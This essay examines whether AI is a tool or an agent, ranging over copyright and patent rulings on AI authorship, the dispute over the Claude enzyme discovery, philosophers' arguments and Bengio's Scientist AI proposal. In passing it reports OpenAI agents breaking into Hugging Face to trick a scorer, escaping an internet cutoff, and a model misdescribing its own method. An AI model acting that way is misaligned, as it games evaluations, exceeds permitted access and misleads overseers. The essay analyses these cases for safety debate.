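On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, so Knobbe Martens goes too far in writing that the denial essentially applies the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) more accurately says that the Court can still take up the question in a later case.

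### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

In January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, people who only write prompts do not control the result well enough to be its authors. It compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. Someone who commissions a painting of a harbour at dawn is not its author, because the instructions convey an idea, and copyright protects only the particular way an idea is expressed.

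As an example, the Office described asking an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture contained such a cat, but the Office had not specified its breed, colour, pose or expression. The picture also showed a human hand, not mentioned in the prompt, holding the newspaper.

A longer prompt can reduce such gaps, but the same prompt may still produce a different picture each time. The Office did not think repeated attempts solved the problem, and compared them to rolling dice again. Some people had objected that Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint landed either. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and used his own movements to apply the paint.

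The Office does accept copyright in some work made with AI. Someone who draws a flower and has a generator add shading may have copyright in the parts of their drawing that remain visible. They may also have copyright in their own changes to a generated picture, or in the way they arrange several pictures.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, is challenging this view in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times before editing the image with other software. The Office would consider his edits only if he excluded what Midjourney had generated. He declined, so the Office refused registration in 2023, and he sued in 2024.

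Midjourney normally returns four pictures at a time. If Allen got four new pictures from each of 624 prompts, he chose from 2,496. Twelve yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of 4,096, so his selection alone specified very little about a picture with many thousands of coloured points. The words of his prompts specified more, though a prompt mostly conveys the idea. This measure is rough and no court uses it, but it shows why hundreds of attempts can leave most of a picture to the machine.

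Allen compares his use of Midjourney to photography, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. A photographer may also take 2,500 pictures and keep one, and nobody doubts that she is its author. Even a careless holiday snapshot gets copyright, though the photographer may have chosen almost nothing except when to press the button. The comparison is a good argument against requiring much effort or skill for copyright.

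It is less convincing about control. Even a careless photographer determines what the camera will record by choosing where and when to take the picture, and she can see most of it beforehand. Allen could not see what his words would produce until Midjourney had generated the image. Users of many generators can reproduce a picture by fixing the random number from which the program starts, but they still cannot foresee the picture the first time.

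In January 2026 the government asked the court to reject Allen's claim, arguing that Midjourney had created the expression he claimed to have authored (US Copyright Office, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Law360's list of events in the case showed no ruling by June.

### Two laws, two kinds of credit

| Question | Patents | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI system be the inventor or author? | No | No |
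| What must a person supply? | A definite idea of the whole invention | The way the work expresses an idea |
| Is a request to an AI system enough? | No, if it states only a goal | No, according to the Copyright Office |
| How do officials treat the AI system? | As a tool, like laboratory equipment | As the source of whatever the user did not control |
| What do they ask applicants? | To name human inventors, whom the Office presumes to be the right ones | To disclose and exclude material that AI generated, unless it is trivial |

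Neither office gives the machine any rights. But the Copyright Office looks at how far the user controlled the result, a question that would hardly arise for a mere tool such as a typewriter, which determines none of a novel's wording. By asking Allen to exclude what Midjourney generated, the Office accepts that something other than his choices determined part of the picture. The Patent Office uses the word "tool" for systems that may also determine part of the result.

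One can reply that the two laws do not conflict, because they protect different things. Patents encourage people to find useful solutions and publish them, and under the Patent Act, how someone made an invention does not count against it. A molecule works equally well however someone found it. Copyright protects a person's expression, so the Copyright Office has to determine whose expression a work contains. If two people independently write the same poem, each has copyright in their own, but a patent holder can stop others from using the invention even if they made it independently.

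This explains why the Copyright Office examines control more closely, and why a chemist can use a computer to search a million known molecules without endangering her patent, provided that she conceived the invention. But where an idea came from still matters, because the third part of the conception test requires the idea to form in the inventor's mind, so a chemist cannot patent a colleague's molecule as her own. If the Patent Office followed the test strictly, it would have to ask the chemist who used a computer which parts came from the machine, as the Copyright Office asks Allen. Instead, it presumes that the named inventors are correct, which usually leaves that question to a later lawsuit.

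### Who found the repeats?

Scientists also give credit for discoveries, but no office decides who gets it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

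Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent found repeated stretches of DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria.

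In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they think a conventional search would have missed this, because such programs sort DNA by features that people choose in advance and overlook anything odd that falls outside them. The agent read the DNA directly and picked out repeats of about 200 letters. As with AlphaGo's move 37, people had set the aim but had not told the machine to look there.

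The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and a second protein beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and the work had not been peer reviewed.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He called Claude's result "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarizes, in Russian, his interview with *The New York Times*. Mestre says that he first saw the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the related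 RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He says they used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had also been uploading drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

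Yoon and colleagues cite the agents' logs and signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These are fairly good evidence that the agent noticed the repeats in the data. They are weaker evidence that Mestre's drafts didn't influence what the agent considered interesting, because an influence from training may not appear in a log. But two groups that examine the same data can easily find the same thing, and independent discovery is the more likely explanation unless somebody shows that the drafts were in the training data. Even if Claude didn't learn of the system from Mestre, he could still have found it first.

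Anthropic's account would be awkward if its scientists wanted a patent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that natural DNA cannot be patented, but the scientists might build an editing tool from it and try to patent that. They would need to conceive the tool themselves, perhaps after experiments had shown what the repeats are for. A request for "interesting new examples" is only a general goal, so the more Claude did alone, the less of the underlying idea they can say they conceived. If Claude had instead taken the idea from Mestre's drafts, a human would have conceived it, but that person would be someone in Copenhagen rather than one of Anthropic's scientists.

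## The public dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent

American patent officials call AI systems tools, and a Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, but calling AI a tool is much more controversial in public debate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says AI is an agent, not a tool. Pope Francis called it an unusual kind of tool. Several scholars have responded that it is a tool and that calling it anything else lets people escape responsibility. Wiener and Samuel had a similar argument in 1960 about a program that could only play checkers.

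### The knife argument

Harari's usual example is a knife. In his World Economic Forum talk in Davos in January 2026, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told political and business leaders that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but that "AI is a knife that can decide by itself." In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026) for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, he defined a tool as something you have full control over. He said a tool can be very dangerous, as nuclear energy is, but it does not make decisions. An agent does make decisions, and his example was a drone with AI, which could decide which of two buildings to crash into.

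His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A tool is a thing that its user fully controls and that makes no decisions.
2. Knives and nuclear energy are tools, because people decide what to do with them.
3. An AI system can make decisions by itself, and can invent things that nobody had thought of.
4. An AI system is therefore not a tool.
5. Anything that makes decisions is an agent, so an AI system is an agent.

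The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the definition in step 1 combines two conditions that don't always go together. A soldier has no control over a landmine after laying it, and the operator in Tyler did not control what the Therac-25 did when she pressed the key to proceed. Neither device made a decision in any interesting sense. On Harari's definition they are not tools, but they are not agents either, so showing that AI is not a tool would not establish what it is. In *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), an interview in Korean Air's magazine Morning Calm, Harari claimed that every artefact from stone tools to the atomic bomb had been entirely under our control, which the Therac-25 disproves.

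Step 3 depends on what "decision" means. If a machine decides whenever it selects from several options, Samuel's program would have decided on every move even with its learning switched off, and B2C2's trading program decided to offer ether at ten bitcoins. AI would then not be the first technology that can make decisions on its own, which is how Harari described it in a talk reported in Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). If deciding means weighing reasons and wanting one outcome more than another, step 3 needs evidence. Harari said in Davos that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but he didn't describe an experiment. In the same talk he said there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything".

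Harari also compared AI to mercenaries. In an old story about the Anglo-Saxon conquest, a king of the Britons hires Anglo-Saxon soldiers to fight the Picts and Scots. They win, see that the country is rich and its people weak, and take it for themselves. Harari thinks that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but overlook it with AI. But the mercenaries rebelled because they wanted the land, and his opponents dispute whether an AI system can want anything in that way.

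### Harari's coffee machine

Harari gave a better example in October 2024 on The Rich Roll Podcast's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think*. A coffee machine that follows a fixed program and never learns is automatic, he said, but it isn't AI. It becomes AI if it has watched you for weeks, predicts that you would like an espresso and makes one before you press a button. It is "really an AI" if it then tells you that it has invented a drink called Bestpresso and poured you a cup.

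This is close to the difference between the coffee machine with twelve listed situations and the one with a trained camera. It supports Harari better than the knife does, because it concerns where the machine's procedure came from. But his story mixes learning with acting unasked and inventing. A machine with a cheap timer can have an espresso ready at seven every morning without learning anything. The machine with the camera learned to recognise cups, but it still needs someone to press a button and will never invent a drink. Taken literally, Harari's requirement that a machine keep learning would also exclude most language models.

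In the same interview, Harari described how Facebook's managers gave its recommendation algorithms the goal of increasing "user engagement", which in practice meant keeping people on the platform longer. The algorithms tested material on users, and material that provoked hatred, fear or greed held their attention best. In Myanmar, the algorithms spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority. Harari argues that this contributed to the ethnic cleansing of 2016 to 2018, though he says hatred of the Rohingya was much older. He also says that by 2018 Facebook had only a handful of people overseeing millions of users there, and they did not speak Burmese.

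He said that the managers had not foreseen this at first, but that they had since learned of it and were not doing nearly enough. He added that the point was "not to absolve the humans from responsibility". In his account, which does not require the algorithms to want anything, the company chose the objective, the algorithms found a way to meet it that nobody had chosen, and the company is still responsible for the result.

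The evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang, who interviewed Harari for Morning Calm, objected that AI finds the best means to a goal but does not set the goal, and that people can still reject its suggestions. Harari replied that recommendations have great power, and that people in Seoul now follow a navigation app with little thought. His reply reasonably answers the point about rejecting suggestions. It does not answer the point about goals, since the driver still chooses the destination, and in Myanmar too the company set the goal.

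### Francis's tool "sui generis"

In June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The Holy See Press Office published the full text as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He began with the traditional view that AI is "above all else a tool", and said that whether it does good or harm will depend on its use. He gave the example of our ancestors, who sharpened flints into knives and used them both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other.

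A few paragraphs later he took part of this back, calling AI almost a tool *sui generis* (of its own kind). The good use of a knife, he said, depends only on the person who holds it, but an AI system can adapt to its task and, if people design it that way, "make choices independent of the person" to reach the goal. He added that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI would have full control over its good use.

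Francis thus accepted much of what Harari says about machines but still called AI a tool, because he distinguished choosing from deciding. In his view, a machine chooses among possibilities by set criteria or by statistics, while a person decides, which takes practical wisdom. Harari thinks machines already make decisions. Francis thought they do not, but he still wanted people to take care not to hand decisions over to them, above all where a weapon might take a life.

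Francis's own example shows why he worried. When deciding whether to grant home confinement, some judges use a program that predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend. In Francis's terms, the program chooses a prediction and the judge decides. But a judge with many cases may simply follow the program, and then its prediction determines what happens to the prisoner, even though the program cannot decide anything. Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding describes what judges ought to do, but it does not ensure that they do it.

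### The case for calling it a tool

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied to Harari, who had repeated his claim on the American television programme *The Daily Show*. She is a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute. She writes that people see AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and argues that only the last view is right. In her view, an agent acts with intention and forethought, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and machines currently can't do these things. She argues that the agency people attribute to machines has passed to those who design and control them. She also rejects "collaborator", because collaborators must have similar status and be able to share moral responsibility.

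Margaryan cites *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024), which borrows a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe AI systems as "intelligent tools, not colleagues", and adds that they are not friends, lovers or fellow citizens either. Ober and Tasioulas think AI systems differ from people in consciousness, understanding, reasoning and autonomous agency. For moral reasons, they would also rather nobody tried to create beings with intellects comparable to people's. Aristotle tried to justify slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature, and Ober and Tasioulas treat this as a warning about what happens when people try to use such beings.

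Much of this is advice about what AI should be. Ober and Tasioulas write that people should understand, develop and deploy AI systems as tools, and Margaryan writes of a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". Such advice would be unnecessary for a hammer, and it has a point only if AI could slip out of our control, as Harari fears. It also raises the practical question of how engineers might design AI to remain a tool.

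In the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, researcher Dominik Schlienger makes the stronger claim that computers cannot become autonomous thinkers. "The computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand," he says, adding that people have written every line of software. That was never relevant to trained systems, because nobody writes their internal numbers. It is no longer true of software either, since AI agents wrote the Rust version of Bun. Schlienger is more persuasive when he says that blaming the technology suits those who profit from it.

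### Holtgrave's robot painter

David Holtgrave's essay *An Agent or a Tool?*, published in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics* in July 2025, defends the tool view more carefully. Holtgrave grants that AI can be described as an agent, but he asks what that description explains when a person is also involved. If a toaster burns the hair of someone who doesn't know how to use it, the toaster's agency is a poor explanation of the burned hair.

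Holtgrave then imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. It can draw a single line the way she wants, but a whole picture comes out wrong. She learns to give more detailed commands and to expect certain results, until she handles the robot as well as a brush. Visitors to her gallery complain that a robot made the picture. Holtgrave argues that they see a second agent only because they don't understand how she works. If they knew what she knows, he says, they would credit her with the painting and blame her for any faults in it.

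He anticipates two replies. The first is that nobody understands how a modern AI system works internally. He answers that photographers learn what a camera will do without knowing its physics. The second is that an AI system may give different results for the same request. He answers that dice do too, and that somebody who throws dice to get a random number is the only agent involved.

The dice example is a good reply to the claim that an unexpected result must reveal a second agent. It is less clear that something stops being an agent once people can predict what it will do. A neuroscientist who could predict the painter's every brushstroke would have no reason to conclude that the painter was not an agent. So if the robot is not an agent, that must be because it lacks something, and the visitors' ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

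The painter also stands beside her robot and wanted the picture, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. It is fair to blame OpenAI for mishandling its tool, but that doesn't explain why the agents went after Hugging Face when they got stuck. They did so because they were trying to trick the scorer. Holtgrave partly allows for this kind of explanation, because he accepts that it may help to think of AI as an agent when it interacts with other computer systems.

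### Agents without intentions

Computer scientists have long used "agent" for programs that nobody credits with a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, gave this usage a definition. An agent, for them, is

- interactive: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomous: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptable: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

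They apply the criteria at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. The same machine can be an agent at one level and not at another. Their criteria give roughly these results for some familiar cases:

| Thing | What the observer takes into account | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Weight and explosion | Yes | No | No |
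| Coffee machine with twelve situations | Buttons, sensors and drinks | Yes | No | No |
| Samuel's program, which plays people and trains against itself | Its moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same program | Its moves, its weights and the rule for adjusting them | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent at work on a long task | Its messages and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The landmine lacks this kind of autonomy because it needs a footstep to set it off. Samuel's program appears twice because a regular opponent would see its play change over the weeks, while Samuel could see a fixed rule operating on changing numbers. Observers may disagree about an AI agent in the same way, because its internal numbers can stay fixed throughout a task while its behaviour changes with what it reads.

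Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on how someone looks at it, because people choose descriptions to suit a purpose. An opponent who wants to beat a game-playing program needs to know that it changes its play, while an engineer who wants to repair it needs to know the rule it follows.

Floridi and Sanders call such things moral agents. They set a threshold for a machine's actions, and call the machine good if it always respects the threshold and evil if it ever violates it. Suppose the threshold for a coffee machine that keeps learning were "no hot water without a cup". If the machine once poured hot water on someone's hand, it would count as evil. Most people would call it dangerous instead, but Floridi and Sanders separate this kind of morality from responsibility, and their agents need no free will or mental states. Their claim that an AI system is an agent is therefore compatible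 with Margaryan's denial that it is one.

### Intention and control

Margaryan and Harari also draw conclusions about control, and there the two meanings of "agent" get them into trouble.

Her argument shows at most that machines have no intentions, not that their users stay in control. The Therac-25 had no intentions, and its operators still lost control of it. Harari argues in the opposite direction, inferring the machine's agency from our loss of control, but nobody has ever proposed that the Therac-25 was an agent. Whether people control a machine depends on what they can see, stop and undo, and we can determine that without a theory of what a mind is.

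The premise that machines lack forethought is also in some doubt. In OpenAI's 2026 test, some agents stopped their own attempts in order to help the others, and one at first paused before running unauthorised code. If forethought and self-regulation are patterns of behaviour, these look like examples, and Margaryan's August 2025 claim now looks wrong. Nobody has shown that the agents have conscious minds, which forethought and self-regulation may require, but lacking those abilities would not reduce the effect of the agents' actions on Hugging Face.

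Agency in Floridi and Sanders's sense matters differently for control. A faulty lift stays stuck until somebody repairs it, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out when they were shut off from the internet. People planning safeguards for a system that adapts its behaviour to reach a goal have to assume that it may get round them, whether or not it intends anything. Harari's warning about AI is sound in this sense, even if AI doesn't have a will of its own as mercenaries do.

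### No technology is neutral

Both sides usually assume that an ordinary tool is neutral, so that all the good or harm comes from its user. Pope Francis questioned this in the speech where he compared AI to a flint knife, saying that "no innovation is neutral". He argued that people make a technology for a purpose, and that it enables some people to do certain things and prevents others from doing them. He applied this even to knives, which helped people survive the cold and also led them to develop the art of war.

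His successor, Leo XIV, made a similar argument in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on the Church's teaching). In paragraphs 92 to 104, he rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool and describes AI as more "cultivated" than "built". He also denies that AI understands anything, but still calls it a valuable tool.

These claims are compatible, because developers can be responsible for a system without having written its procedure. Similarly, a gardener growing a hedge chooses the seed, the soil and where to prune, but doesn't design each leaf. Nobody thinks the hedge understands gardening, and if it blocks the neighbour's path, the neighbour complains to the gardener. The comparison is of little use for understanding AI agents, however, because they can take actions, such as breaking into someone else's computer system, that have no equivalent in a hedge.

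No technology is neutral, so a lack of neutrality can't be what separates AI from knives. But it does correct the claim that everything depends on the user. Francis mentioned that an unpaid parking fine from years ago could affect whether a prisoner gets home confinement. The judge who reads the program's prediction never chose to count parking fines. Somebody else selected that category, or trained the program on records that contained it. A company that sells such a program may like the phrase "only a tool" because it puts all the responsibility on the judge. Calling the program a tool can therefore obscure who is in charge, just as calling it an agent can.

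Francis also said that a technology always includes the worldview of those who invented it. This describes a list of categories written by hand better than it describes a trained system, which may learn a pattern that its developers didn't know about and would have rejected.

Some philosophers have looked for a term between "tool" and "agent". Brey (2014) argues that artefacts that contribute to a morally important outcome are better called "moral factors" than moral agents. The reoffending program would be a moral factor because it affects who goes home, but nobody could blame it.

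Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call the choice between tool and moral subject a false dichotomy. They doubt that "tool" is quite right, because a tool in Heidegger's sense has a definite purpose, and companies now sell AI systems for almost any purpose. Holtgrave, by contrast, uses Heidegger to argue that AI is a tool much like a hammer. Schmitz and Bryson accept calling AI systems agents, in the sense of active things with no moral status. They would hold only people accountable, on practical grounds. Officials behave well partly because they want promotion and fear prison, and a system that doesn't respond to penalties can't take their place in a chain of responsibility.

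Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which no one ends up responsible, for example when a benefits office blames its software and the supplier blames the office. Margaryan fears that the word "agent" will produce such arrangements. Carro and Lagnado's experiments, in which people mostly blamed the AI once it had chosen the method, give her fear some support. Schmitz and Bryson attribute ethics sinks to decisions about how to design the technology and the office. They want a clear line of accountable people, staff who can verify that the system works correctly, and no AI where it would weaken an office's legitimacy or long-term stability. Verification is probably the hardest to achieve with a trained system, because an official who checks one refused benefit learns little about whether the system will decide later cases correctly.

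## Proposals to build AI that stays a tool

Margaryan, and Ober and Tasioulas, want AI to remain a tool, but they leave it to others to work out how. Several people who have tried treat being a tool as something a developer can design into a system. The success of their proposals depends on whether the system remains a tool when its users would prefer an agent.

### Karnofsky's two steps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early proposal in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised a research group that hoped to build a very capable agent with goals friendly to people. He thought the group had neglected a safer option, which he called "tool" AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of his critique, starts with the example of Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and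 likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent begin in the same way:

1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
2. The tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. The agent carries the action out.

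If programmers can separate these steps, they can always write the version that explains. Karnofsky believed they could separate them in practically all software of the time, and that people should expect very capable AI to work this way by default.

Some objected that a system may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and tells a person what else to collect and why. Others objected that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such a person would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, but it implies that a safe design doesn't protect anyone from people who choose a different one.

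The proposal has turned out to be a poor forecast, since AI companies now sell agents. The separation it relies on still exists, because a language model only produces text and a conventional program acts on that text. Explaining the calculation has turned out to be harder. A route planner can display its distances and traffic estimates, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used.

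### Twenty lines of code

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a language model how to halve her monthly bill for data storage. It suggests deleting a folder of backups. She remembers that the folder may hold the only copy of last year's orders, so she keeps it.

After a few weeks she gets tired of copying the model's suggestions by hand and writes a harness of about twenty lines that runs them as commands until the bill is low enough. This time the harness deletes the backups before she hears of them. The model's weights are the same as before, and the only change is that she no longer takes part in Karnofsky's second step.

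People turn tools into agents for ordinary reasons. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, a system administrator called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression" in automating any process. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage took long experience and many errors, and surprises still occurred.

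*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool may even recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan given their resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. The title exaggerates, because the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. The shop owner could get this advice as an honest answer to her question, and she could turn it down.

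### Why Branwen expects agents to win

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks few people will turn down agent AIs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence.

The commercial argument is that people are slow. If a person takes up a share h of the time a job needs, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then by a rule called Amdahl's law

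speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When the person takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole job. In the translation of Bun, for example, the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. If Sumner had spent one minute approving each repair, he would have needed 267 hours. Even without sleep, that is slightly more than the 11 days the entire project took.

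A person can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play each other with the help of chess programs. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

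Branwen's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose one of 1,024 changes to a program has broken it. Someone who can choose each test after seeing the last result can apply half the changes, see whether the fault appears, rule out half of them, and repeat until the faulty change is found, which takes ten tests. Someone who has to try the changes one at a time in a fixed order needs about 500 tests on average. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

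But many of the choices he lists happen inside the computation, such as which parts of an input to examine or which examples to train on. A system can make those choices without the power to delete a folder. When learning requires tests in the outside world, a tool can propose them for a person to run. This is slower, so the commercial argument still applies.

### Where a delay costs money

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, gives some evidence of how far Branwen's prediction has held among firms. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were extending their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 per cent.

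Many jobs are less urgent. The shop owner loses very little if she takes a day to decide about her backups. A company that uses thousands of agents can still have employees approve the agents' riskier actions.

Branwen also gives no date for the adoption of agents. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop it, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Designers of safer systems may therefore have more time in some industries than in others.

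### An AI that only estimates probabilities

A different objection is that the AI's advice could itself serve a goal that nobody chose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If that is right, leaving out the step that carries out an action isn't enough.

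The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design for AI that would stay a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one state of the world to another. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have plenty of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

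The world model favours theories that are short and fit the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Take the shop's backups. On one theory, there is a second copy of the orders elsewhere. On another, the folder holds the only copy. If the second theory takes two more bits to state, it starts with a quarter of the weight of the first. Now suppose the records show that a program updates the folder every night, and that this is twice as likely if the folder is the only copy. The weights are then two to one, or 2/3 and 1/3. If deleting the folder would lose needed data with a probability of 1 per cent on the first theory and 70 per cent on the second, then

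P(loss) = 2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.24

A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1 per cent. Averaging over the theories prevents this kind of overconfidence.

Real questions involve too many theories to list, so the inference machine would be a neural network trained to approximate the average. As with Haiku, nobody would write its procedure. Bengio and colleagues want to control what training selects for. They argue that more computing power would bring the network closer to a single correct probability, leaving no room for answers selected for their effects.

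### The proof of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a much more mathematical version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets two main requirements for training.

Under a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, if a shop employee once wrote "these backups are redundant", developers must not train the model on that sentence as a fact. They record that the employee wrote it, and the model has to estimate separately whether it is true. The researchers hope that the model will then learn to explain people's lies and ambitions rather than imitate them, as a language model may when it continues human text.

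The other requirement is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. A model's prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If developers rewarded the model for being right, they would be selecting for self-fulfilling predictions. Under the new design, they train each model on a fixed set of data. They can add the bank's failure to a later model's data like any other event, but they can't use it to choose between versions of the current model.

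Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause some specified harm even with safeguards around it:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, the possible predictors can be sorted into groups whose members have about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

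Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the design's safety depends on them far more than on the inequality. Nobody has yet finished an algorithm for sorting claims from facts. The proof also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, so if the model's data didn't show that the backups mattered, the shop would lose its orders and the theorem would still hold.

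### Putting the predictor in the loop

A Scientist AI never outputs a command to run, so the shop owner's twenty lines would not work with it as written. But she could change them to list possible actions and ask it for probabilities.

| Possible action | Chance of halving the bill | Chance of losing needed data | Odds of loss compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 80 per cent | 24 per cent | About 15 times as high |
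| Delete old product photos | 30 per cent | 3 per cent | About 1.5 times as high |
| Ask the storage company for a discount | 15 per cent | 2 per cent | The same |

If her program always takes the action that the predictor gives the highest chance of halving the bill, it deletes the backups. The predictor has no goal, but the program adds one, so together they make an agent.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees cover neither misuse nor the safety of agents built on the predictor. The researchers propose a guardrail in which the surrounding code uses the predictor to estimate how much an output would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks anything above a limit. If the shop's program applied the same check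 to its actions, with the limit set at three times the odds, it would skip the backups and delete the photos. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent proposes a software patch and a Scientist AI forecasts the likely consequences. The arrangement also includes independent verification and operational controls.

A company that keeps the predictor on its own computers can make sure that every request passes through the guardrail, but anyone with their own copy can delete it. The design still has an advantage over an ordinary agent, because the goal is in a short program that people can read. If the program contains the goal "halve the bill", everyone can see who set that objective and what it omits. Even the developers of a reward model have to run it to find out what it scores highly.

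### Leaving out one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He holds that nobody should build such a system until its makers can guarantee that it is secure. AlphaGo was highly capable and chose its own moves, but it could only play Go. A question-answering model can be intelligent and general without being highly autonomous, as long as people decide what to do with its answers. Aguirre counts systems like these as tools and believes they can provide almost everything people want from AI.

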